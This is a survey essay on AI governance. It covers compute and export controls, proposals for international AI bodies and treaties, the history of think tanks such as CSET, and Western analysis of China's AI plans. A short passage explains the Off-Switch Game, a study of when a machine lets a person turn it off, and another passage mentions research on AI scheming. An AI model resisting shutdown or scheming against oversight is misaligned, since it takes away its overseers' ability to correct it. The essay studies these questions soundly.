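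Training thresholds also miss inference compute, which is used to run a model after it has been trained. A small model that makes many attempts can sometimes match a larger one that makes fewer, so two models on the same side of a threshold may differ greatly in what they can do. The problem has grown since 2024, when OpenAI began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Export controls face a similar difficulty. In *The H20 Problem*, the Washington think tank IFP urged the US government to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and tighten its rules on inference chips.

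Defenders of compute governance can reply that serving millions of users still takes thousands of chips in large data centres, which governments can monitor. Such monitoring helps with a company that sells a dangerous product worldwide, but much less with a criminal who runs one copy.

Smuggling threatens the controls more directly, though how much depends heavily on the number of chips. On the same assumptions as before, 500 smuggled H100s would take nearly eight years to train the model in the example, while 5,000 would take about nine months. Small smuggling operations are therefore unlikely to supply a frontier developer, but an organised network might. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, and IFP wants the US government to track chips after export.

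Export controls depend on there being few suppliers, and in the long run they may encourage new ones. Chinese companies that can't buy foreign chips have more reason to buy domestic ones, even if they are worse. When Huawei sold a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023, some observers feared that the controls were speeding up China's progress, while others replied that China had sought independence long before the controls. It was a "7-nanometre" chip, the most advanced generation that Khan had thought Chinese fabs could reach without EUV machines. His forecast that China would fail to build a competitive lithography industry runs until 2029.

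## What international institutions did early scholars propose?

The United States could restrict chip exports with the help of a few allies, but rules for AI developers worldwide would need many more countries to take part. From 2017 onward, scholars proposed international bodies to write such rules, check compliance, spread the benefits of AI, or fund safety research.

### Forums before regulators

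Chidambaram's *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) called for a single regulator covering every application of AI. In 2018, legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed a more cautious plan, an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would bring governments, companies and academics together to discuss policy and write common standards.

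In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) argued that an international AI organization should begin by issuing non-binding guidelines from a neutral host country. It could perhaps gain powers later, much as a 1947 trade agreement, the GATT, grew into the World Trade Organization (WTO). International law is "hard" when its rules are precise and binding and a third party, such as a court, interprets them, and "soft" when any of these features is weak. Countries would be tempted to break AI rules and could easily hide it, which is a reason to want hard law. But governments did not yet agree on what to regulate, and they would not let outsiders decide about weapons.

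Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed a new international body that no country would have to obey. They hoped to reach governments before they adopted conflicting national rules, which are politically hard to reverse. By 2020 they thought an existing body, such as the OECD's new AI observatory or UNESCO, might fill this role, and that adding another could be counterproductive.

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. First, institutions that strengthen a norm against a weapon can slow its spread. Second, organised experts can help bring about arms control, as Adler had argued. Third, complex systems produce "normal accidents" even when everyone does their job, so a treaty that requires human control of AI weapons may fail to prevent accidents even if every country obeys it.

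Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, thought a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but narrower limits might work. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. By that reasoning, they are more likely to give up a weapon that kills indiscriminately than software that schedules supplies.

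Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach preferred to build on the G20, whose members include the United States and China. Their brief for the 2020 G20 summit in Saudi Arabia, *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a permanent committee of heads of government and important non-state representatives. The committee would track risks, find gaps and conflicts in existing rules, issue early warnings and help negotiate treaties, but would not enforce anything. A separate secretariat would hear from civil society and from countries outside the G20.

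Jelinek and colleagues expected support from middle powers, which have a strong interest in multilateral institutions. They expected resistance from larger powers that feared losing influence and from big companies that liked their informal access to the G20. They suggested starting with a voluntary forum, which would not require reforming the G20.

### One body or many?

These plans assumed that the world needed a central coordinator for AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) tested that assumption against the history of other international agreements. They defined centralisation as the degree to which one global institution oversees a set of issues. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

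One argument for a single international AI body is that it would have more power. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Where no such authority exists, agreements can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Another argument is that a single body would be cheaper to deal with. When many organisations hold meetings on AI, poorer countries and small campaign groups cannot afford to attend them all.

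The first argument for many bodies is speed, because large memberships can slow negotiations. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. This comparison exaggerates the effect of a large membership, because the later talks also covered services, farming and intellectual property. But a delay of that length would be very serious for AI, because at the growth rate Epoch measured up to 2023, the largest training runs would become tens of thousands of times larger in 91 months.

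A central body may also be brittle. Lobbyists need to capture only one institution, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues point out that a network fails in this way only if all its members fail at once. But this advantage depends on members having overlapping responsibilities. If only one body deals with autonomous weapons, its failure leaves nobody responsible for them.

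Strict rules also discourage countries from joining a central body. Negotiators put few legal obligations into the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. With several smaller agreements, a powerful country might accept some rules even if it would reject the whole package.

Cihon and colleagues found that two other considerations could favour either side. The first is that when several bodies cover an issue, governments and campaigners can choose the one that suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property away from a UN trade body, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners also changed forums, and won a treaty banning landmines. The second is that separate bodies sometimes learn to coordinate. Many trade agreements came together in the WTO, but only after decades.

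"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" favoured a central body if it was powerful, adaptable and responsible for a manageable set of related issues. Periodic renegotiation, expiry dates and separate modules could help the body keep up with technology. A badly designed body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it might block better ones.

For the time being, Cihon and colleagues advised researchers to monitor the existing bodies through surveys and analysis of their documents. Researchers would check whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies help one another, and whether anyone is dealing with problems that no body yet covers, such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare. These measures are sensible, but Cihon and colleagues did not say how bad the results would have to be before governments should centralise AI governance.

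Early scholars also recognised that the main obstacle might be geopolitical, in which case a new structure would not remove it. The United States supported the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank from the start, but it did not support the International Panel on AI, which Canada and France proposed in 2018. It blocked the panel at the G7 in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD.

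### The proposals of 2023

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The IAEA is best known for inspecting nuclear sites, but an international body could also do other things. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four possible bodies. The team included Dafoe, Robert Trager of Oxford, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

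| Body | Task | Existing models | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on risks and opportunities | IPCC, the UN's climate science panel | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them, perhaps monitor compliance | UN aviation agency (ICAO); Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering; IAEA | Slow standard-setting; persuading countries to join |
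| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous technology; poor infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct large-scale safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory; ITER, a fusion project | Access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from companies |

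The Commission would require the least of its members, but it would have much less research to assess than the IPCC, on which it was modeled. The IPCC's latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while there was no comparable literature on the risks of advanced AI. Ho and colleagues thought a smaller and less official panel might have to do the work if a broad one became too slow or political.

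The Governance Organization could monitor countries more or less strictly. Countries might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris agreement, or let outsiders review their regulations, as they do for ICAO. Under the strictest option, inspectors would visit large data centres. Countries might join because they shared the concern about risk, wanted technical help, or would otherwise lose access to AI or chips.

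The Collaborative could provide that reward by giving its technology only to countries that accepted the rules. Only a powerful model would be worth much as a reward, but a powerful general-purpose model is also useful for attacks. Ho and colleagues therefore considered excluding countries likely to use it for hostile purposes.

The Safety Project is one version of a "CERN for AI". The American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably start it, and other countries would join later. It would have its own engineers and computing power, and companies would let its researchers study their models. The researchers could run some tests through a company's online interface. To study how a model works internally, they would need its weights, which companies are afraid of losing, though an older model might be enough. Researchers could hold joint posts with companies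 so that the companies did not lose their safety staff.

Ho and colleagues discussed a shared laboratory that would instead build frontier AI itself as a possible role for the Collaborative. They thought a neutral coalition with advanced technology might make countries less afraid of falling behind. But if national projects continued, the laboratory could become one more competitor, and in most versions of the 2013 race model an extra team increases the danger.

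Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, gave the most specific answer to why countries would comply. Their International AI Organization would certify countries or other jurisdictions instead of companies. It would check whether a country's regulations met international standards and whether the country enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. Countries can similarly close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified.

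Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the organisation and use their trade policies to attract others. Suppose a country saves $1 billion a year by leaving its AI developers unregulated and makes $4 billion a year in profit from exports that use AI. If members buy a tenth of those exports, a ban on importing them costs the country $400 million a year, so it has no reason to join. If members buy half, the ban costs $2 billion and joining is cheaper. Each new member raises the cost of staying out, so the size of the founders' markets matters a great deal.

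The plan would be hard to enforce at the border, because a customs officer cannot tell which AI system helped design a car. It might also conflict with WTO rules, a problem that led environmental negotiators to avoid trade measures. The plan leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, which Trager and colleagues thought needed separate rules.

*International AI institutions*, by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts the growing list of proposals into seven models by function. Four of these cover building scientific consensus, coordinating regulation, joint research and sharing benefits, and broadly match the bodies that Ho and colleagues described. The review treats enforcement and political agreement on norms as separate models, and adds another for stabilisation and emergency response, which is not the main task of any of the four bodies. For example,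 a standards body that takes years to agree on a rule could do little about a dangerous model that had just leaked.

### What governments set up

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that the world would get a "regime complex", several institutions with separate but related roles, instead of one AI agency. That describes the situation in 2026 fairly well, and governments have mostly created the bodies that demand the least of them.

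The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI closely resembles the proposed Commission. It first met in March 2026, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned policymakers that clear evidence on AI may come too late to act on, which amounts to Collingridge's dilemma.

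Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, discusses the panel's other difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Scientists need independence to produce credible assessments, while governments need assessments that account for political realities. He warns that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance the two.

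A few days after the report, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups were due to meet in Geneva for the two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The Dialogue resembles the voluntary forum that Jelinek and colleagues wanted, but it is under the UN instead of the G20. By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second Dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged them to organise it around the panel's findings.

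The network of national AI institutes does a small part of the Safety Project's work. Nine countries and the European Union founded the network in 2024, without China. Its members compare methods for testing models, and the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 that year. But each institute works for its own government, and the institutes share no laboratory.

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join. The convention goes further than the soft law Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought possible at first, but it lets governments exempt national security and gives them some choice in how they apply it to private companies. Unlike the organisation Trager and colleagues designed, it does not use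 import bans to make other countries join.

### Treaties to halt or limit development

Some recent proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to. Less advanced AI work that still carried some risk could continue under international supervision, but only in member countries. Only those countries could own chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

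The drafters compare their text with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to keep an existing threat in check, whereas theirs is meant to stop one from ever existing, even by accident. They believe that a single violation anywhere could be disastrous, so parties would have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent development in countries outside the treaty. If those measures include sabotage or force, countries may join because they feel threatened, and the treaty could provoke the conflict it is supposed to avoid.

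*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty, which would let development continue unless the risks became unacceptable. Such a treaty would be easier for governments to accept, but they would have to agree in advance on what risk is unacceptable and who decides.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers what such agreements should try to achieve and how countries might leave them. Exit matters because arms control treaties usually allow it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Under an AI treaty, a notice period would give other countries time to respond, but a country that had kept its chips could resume training as soon as the period ended. A treaty that also limited stocks of chips would slow that down.

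### Cheating, great powers and poorer countries

Governments may refuse to join a strict agreement because they expect others to cheat or because they fear that inspectors will steal their secrets. Ho and colleagues note that negotiations over verification are always difficult and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. They add that monitoring large data centres, as in Shavit's scheme, might ease both concerns.

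How reliable verification must be depends on the agreement's purpose. A standards body can make AI safer even if a few members cheat, but a ban on superintelligence needs almost perfect monitoring if its drafters are right that a single breakout would be a disaster.

The countries with the most advanced AI also have the least reason to accept limits on it. Other countries could agree on limits without them. An article from Uppsala University (2026) recommended this in September for autonomous weapons, because the states most active in developing them were blocking consensus in UN talks. The proposal follows the Oslo treaty against cluster bombs, which has 111 signatories and has damaged the reputation of countries that still use the bombs. This approach suits weapons whose use is visible on a battlefield, but it would do little about a secret training run. A treaty on frontier AI without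 the United States and China would also leave out most of the leading developers.

Cihon and colleagues mention a different strategy of splitting a large agreement into separate treaties on matters such as testing and liability, so that powerful countries can ratify at least some of them. Ho and colleagues add that the major powers may come to see the safety of advanced AI as a shared interest. Neither reply helps much if a government thinks it can win a race safely.

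Poorer countries have a different complaint. A brief from the T20 (2023), a network of think tanks that advises the G20, argued that existing initiatives did not reflect the realities of the Global South. New America's *Bridging the AI Governance Divide* (2024) warned that economic gaps would widen if richer countries went on designing most AI policy for themselves. The UN panel and Dialogue partly answer this complaint by giving these countries a place in the discussion, but not much power over companies based elsewhere.

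Trade penalties could make the problem worse. A country with few trained regulators might fail certification even if it had no dangerous AI developers, and lose exports as a result. Ho and colleagues propose giving such countries money and technical help. They also cite as an encouraging precedent the many countries outside FATF that follow its standards on money laundering. But those countries are following rules that others wrote, which is what critics in the Global South object to.

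## Which universities and think tanks took up the subject?

Many of the scholars who proposed these international bodies worked at a few universities and think tanks. A centre run by philosophers tended to study different questions from one run by computer scientists or lawyers, even when their researchers had the same fears about AI.

| Centre | Founded | Home | Main question | Characteristic output |
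|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Cambridge, in a humanities research centre | What could destroy humanity, and how can people prevent it? | The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, written with FHI and others |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | 2015 | Berkeley, School of Information | How will new technology change security? | A 2023 risk-management guide for developers of general-purpose AI |
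| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Cambridge, led by philosophers | How can people make the best of AI? | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about the language of an AI race |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | Berkeley, computer science | How can a machine learn what people want? | A model of when a machine lets people switch it off |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | 2017 | Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab | How can automated systems serve the public interest? | A comparison of 36 sets of AI principles |
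| AI Now Institute | 2017 | New York University | Whom do automated systems harm, and who answers for it? | A 2018 plan for public agencies to assess their algorithms |
| Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) | 2019 | Stanford, across its schools | How can AI improve human life? | The AI Index, a yearly collection of data |
| Institute for Law & AI | 2020, as the Legal Priorities Project | Independent | What can law do about extreme risks from AI? | Maas's review of the field |

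### Philosophers at Cambridge

CSER's founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* (2013), by an FHI researcher who was helping to run CSER, describes the following nine months. Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities agreed to host CSER, and Tallinn paid for its first lectures, workshops and grant applications. In January 2013 the team asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme, with Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta among the lead researchers. If the bid succeeded, they expected to start hiring a full research team in spring 2014.

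The Leverhulme Centre opened in 2016 under Price. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, said it would build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI and place those concerns in a broader context, including different kinds of intelligence and autonomous weapons. Its researchers studied kinds of intelligence partly by running a competition in 2019 in which AI systems attempted tests that scientists normally give to animals. The centre also studied the stories people tell about AI. A paper by Cave, a philosopher by training, and Ó hÉigeartaigh treats rhetoric about an AI race as a possible cause of conflict.

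In November 2023 Cambridge combined both centres with a third, on human-inspired AI, in an Institute for Technology and Humanity within its School of Arts and Humanities. By then CSER's director was Matthew Connelly, a historian of government secrecy who worries most about nuclear war. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the Leverhulme Centre's master's course in AI ethics was entering its fourth year, with students from technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service. Few independent think tanks can award degrees, so university centres have an advantage in training people who will never become researchers.

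### Computer scientists, lawyers and critics

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded CHAI with other academics in 2016. Its best-known work on human control is *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, which examines when a machine has a reason to let a person turn it off.

Suppose a machine can take an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine instead waits for the user, who allows the action only if it is good, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine designed to satisfy its user's preferences, but uncertain what they are, therefore does best by leaving the decision to the user.

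The result weakens if people make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, which is better than acting at once only if q is below 40%. A machine that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting. The model also assumes that the person at the switch should be there. A political scientist would probably first ask who that person is and whether their employer would let them use the switch.

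Berkeley's other centre, in the School of Information, treated AI as a security problem for organisations. Its 2023 guide adapted NIST's risk framework for developers of general-purpose models. The two centres produced quite different work, which suggests that a centre's department shaped its research more than its university did.

The Harvard and MIT initiative drew on Harvard's experience in internet law and the Media Lab's experience in design and engineering. Tim Hwang, who wrote the early paper on governing AI through hardware, directed it for a time. Most of its work dealt with systems already in use, such as the software that courts use to assess defendants. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld and colleagues at Berkman Klein compared 36 sets of principles from governments, companies and campaign groups and found eight common themes, including privacy and accountability.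 The list is useful to a lawyer drafting a rule, but it does not show whether anyone follows the principles.

AI Now grew out of Crawford and Whittaker's 2016 symposium and later left New York University. Its researchers included social scientists and lawyers. In 2018 it proposed a plan for public agencies to disclose their automated systems, assess their effects and let outside researchers examine them. The first directors of Stanford's institute were a computer scientist, Fei-Fei Li, and a philosopher, John Etchemendy. The institute took over the AI Index from other researchers at Stanford, who had started it to track measures such as publications, investment and new laws.

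The Institute for Law & AI began as a group of legal scholars interested in longtermism. Lawyers raised questions that the other groups often skipped, such as whether an agency already has the authority to regulate a model and what a definition in a statute would cover.

Founders choose a home that suits their interests, so these differences do not prove that a discipline determines what its members study. A philosopher who worries about extinction, for example, will probably start a centre among philosophers. FHI's early years are better evidence. Sandberg recalls that when it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, they felt strong pressure to pay the bills by writing papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics. Academics from outside the institute also sat on its appointment panels, which limited whom it could hire.

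### A think tank built around data

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in early 2019 in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, in Washington. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had led IARPA, which funds advanced research for the US intelligence agencies. In Georgetown's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he said demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply. As an official, he had to decide which technologies the country should develop or defend against, usually with less data than he wanted, because he had little time or could not reach the right experts.

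Georgetown University announced CSET as the largest American centre for AI and policy, at a time when there were few others. Helen Toner, who helped found it, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that when people heard about a whole organisation working on technology and security, they asked, "Like, four people?" The first staff included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former judge, and people who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

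Matheny decided that CSET would spend its first two years on AI. Its researchers would compare countries' AI industries, study how skilled people and knowledge move between countries, and examine how AI might change other technologies, such as cyber weapons. He worried more about how easily the AI systems of 2019 failed than about how powerful they were, since a computer science student could fool most of them. These priorities were much closer to a defence official's than to Dafoe's, although the same foundation paid for both CSET and much of FHI's work.

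CSET's main innovation was to employ its own data scientists. A data team of nine supported more than 30 analysts, according to Schneider's *CSET* (2022), an interview with Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick. One of its products, the Map of Science, started with about 240 million research papers. The team grouped them by research problem into about 240,000 clusters, then removed the inactive ones, leaving about 126,000. An official can filter the clusters to find, for example, those that are growing fast and have military funding.

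People can use the map to find topics they have never heard of and so couldn't search for by keyword. Murdick said no company would build such a tool because too few people would pay for it. The map covers only published research, which is an important gap because leading AI companies now keep much of their best work private, as armies always have.

CSET also specialised in translation. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 documents, mostly Chinese, and published 192 of them, including China's five-year plan and Russia's national AI strategy. Its translators add notes on the source and on difficult terms so readers can tell a binding regulation from a professor's proposal.

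Long-term funding gave CSET's researchers unusual freedom. Murdick let Saif Khan, a former patent attorney, spend several years studying semiconductors when few policymakers cared about the machines that make them. Schneider estimated that some CSET reports cost more than $750,000, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for a typical think-tank report.

### CSET's growth and its position in 2026

CSET grew quickly, from two people to more than 50 full-time staff by 2021, when it announced an enlarged grant from Open Philanthropy. CSET (2023) counted 63 full-time staff in its annual report for that year, when it published more than 50 reports. It has since shrunk, and in July 2026 its *Our Team* page listed 49 people, not counting affiliates and non-resident fellows. The two counts may treat part-time staff differently, but that probably does not explain the whole difference of 14.

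Toner took over from Murdick as interim director of CSET in September 2025 and has since become executive director. She comes from the AI safety community, but told ChinaTalk that most of her colleagues are not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will soon transform the world. CSET has no house view, so its researchers can disagree in public. In 2025 it held a workshop on AI that automates AI research and began hiring for work on frontier AI. Toner argued that researchers could now study such questions with evidence, because existing systems had become more like the ones people feared.

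CSET (2026) listed AI governance among its priorities for the year, alongside the American and Chinese technology industries, military uses of AI, and a new project that uses language models to find emerging areas of science.

CSET now has more competitors, partly because others copied it. Toner pointed out that RAND had built a very large programme on technology and security and that CSIS, another Washington think tank, was publishing more translations and data graphics. AI has also reduced the labour some of this work takes. ChinaTalk's host said he could now make in two hours a data graphic that he once thought needed a team like CSET's.

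Toner replied that a larger team can still do work that one person can't check. CSET's staff used language models to sort almost 3,000 Chinese military contracts and to recognise when different names in a huge dataset refer to the same company. They could compare several models and test the results. This is a good argument for working on difficult datasets, but it also means CSET can no longer stand out just by having data.

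CSET's independence has also become harder to demonstrate. In 2022 Murdick said CSET took no money from companies or governments, to avoid conflicts of interest. Its list of donors for 2025 included Google's charitable arm, Apple and Nvidia, but not Open Philanthropy. CSET says it accepts money only from donors who respect its independence, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. But CSET studies export controls on Nvidia's chips, so readers who distrust its conclusions now have a reason they lacked in 2022. In September 2026 CSET advertised for a National Security Applications of AI Research Lead who would also help write proposals and meet possible funders.

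### The older think tanks

Established think tanks mostly added AI to their existing programmes. Several had far more money than CSET. According to Schneider, Brookings had revenue of $85 million in 2020 and CSIS $40 million, while CSET received a little over $10 million a year. But the larger think tanks divided their money among many subjects and usually depended on several funders paying for separate projects.

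The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which specialises in defence, examined AI's role in weapons and military competition. It published Scharre and Lamberth's study of which military uses of AI governments might agree to limit.

RAND approached AI through nuclear strategy, as it had approached computers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Geist and Lohn, considered the effects of AI that helped countries find hidden missile launchers. Even if the AI did not work, a country's fear of losing its launchers could create the danger Schelling described, in which one side strikes first. Lohn later moved to CSET, and Matheny became RAND's president in 2022. RAND's more recent AGI research and CSET therefore have some of the same people behind them.

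International affairs researchers at the Carnegie Endowment examined treaties, the UN and foreign regulation, and predicted a "regime complex" for AI. Brookings, which has many experts on domestic policy and trade, started a forum with a Brussels think tank in 2020. There, officials from the European Union and six countries, including the United States and Japan, discussed how to keep their AI rules compatible.

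These institutions also attract people leaving government. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as head of CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, CSIS made him vice president of its economic security and technology department (CSIS 2026). A small specialist institute would find it harder to offer a former official a comparable job.

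### New specialists and the size of the field

Other researchers founded organisations devoted to extreme risks or advanced AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, set up in London in 2019, advises the British government on AI, biological threats and how to manage extreme risks. Its report *Future Proof* (2021), by Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, recommended that the government appoint a chief risk officer, who would be responsible for dangers that no single ministry covers.

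The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of a research team at Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, and took its present name in 2023. That year O'Brien, Ee and Williams published *Deployment Corrections*, a plan for what a developer should do if it discovers a dangerous ability after releasing a model. The options include limiting who can use the model, blocking some uses and withdrawing it. None works well once the developer has published the model's weights.

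The field was still small when these groups appeared. In *Preventing an AI-Related Catastrophe* (2022), Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity linked to effective altruism, estimated that about 400 people worldwide (range 200 to 1,000) worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. He thought about three quarters of them did technical research, which leaves roughly 100 for governance, strategy and advocacy combined.

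A broader definition gives a much larger number. CSET alone had more than 50 full-time staff at the time, most of whom studied security or competition rather than extinction. Including AI Now, the Harvard and MIT groups and corporate governance specialists would raise the total further. The narrow count still shows that the people most worried about extreme risks were few enough that nearly all of them could have known one another.

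### Why so few joined departments

University departments usually hire slowly, for jobs that may last decades, and look for people whose work others in the discipline can judge. Research on compute thresholds may be too technical for a political science journal and too political for a computer science conference, so even excellent work may not lead to a permanent post. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI at first had none of these.

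Journals are slow too. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, so an article started on the day he signed it could easily have come out after the order was revoked. Think tanks can publish in weeks, while a legislator may still be able to use the result.

Technical safety researchers also left universities, partly because they, like governance researchers, needed to work quickly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Safety researchers also wanted access to expensive models, which is less important for someone studying treaties.

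Many groups tried to combine the university and the think tank by setting up a university centre that ran on outside money. Such a centre can use the university's name and recruit its students. More than 70 Georgetown students had worked as research assistants for CSET by 2021, according to The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*. But the centre depends on both its donors and its host university, as FHI found in its dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

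Fewer independent reviewers checked research done outside university departments. Authors often publish reports on their organisation's website after comments from colleagues, who may share their assumptions. Transformer describes this problem in AI safety, where a small group of researchers, funders and friends can mistake agreement for evidence. It cites a warning that research on AI scheming may repeat the errors of earlier scientists who believed they had taught apes language.

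Peer review would not solve all of this. Reviewers in machine learning are unpaid and overworked, and some now give the job to ChatGPT. Careful think tanks also have substitutes for peer review. Schneider praised CSET, for example, for stating how confident it was in each claim, which makes mistakes easier to find. But sympathetic colleagues are less likely than a hostile expert from another discipline to question a study's premise, so a report that only they have read may never face that test.

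The lack of tenure-track posts has a slower effect. A tenured professor can pursue an unpopular question for years and criticise any funder, while a researcher on a two-year grant has to consider how to get the next one. Professors also supervise doctoral students, so a field with few professors trains few researchers through doctorates. AI governance has relied heavily on fellowships instead. A fellow typically gets a few months of supervision, enough to write a policy paper but much less than a doctoral student gets to learn a method.

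## How did Western research on China's AI policy grow?

Research on AI races and treaties relied on assumptions about what the Chinese government wanted, and in 2017 only a few people in the West were checking those assumptions against Chinese documents. On 20 July that year, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas of AI by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) in annual output for China's core AI industry.

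DigiChina, a new project at the Washington think tank New America, published the plan in English within two weeks as *Full Translation* (2017). According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, a US Air Force reposting of the text, the translators were Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania. They and their colleagues also explained what they translated. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

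Kania studied the military side in *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), published by CNAS, using Chinese official plans, news reports, and articles by military scholars. Strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected AI to change the character of war, and a few predicted that combat would eventually move too fast for human decisions. Kania thought the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to leave such decisions to machines. She warned of a destabilising arms race and urged the US government to look for ways to reduce the risk while investing more in its own research.

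She had much better evidence of what strategists wrote than of what the army could do. She said that the PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy and that its officers probably disagreed among themselves. She also found that careful study of American programmes had influenced the officers' early thinking, so some of the ambitions that alarmed American readers were partly a response to American ambitions.

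### Ding's index

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at GovAI, tried to measure how far China was from its goals. He divided AI capability into four drivers and estimated each country's share of the world total of each. He averaged the four scores to get his AI Potential Index, on which 100 would mean that one country controlled all AI.

| Driver | Measures (share of world total) | China | US |
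|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of FPGAs, a reprogrammable type of chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four drivers | **17** | **33** |

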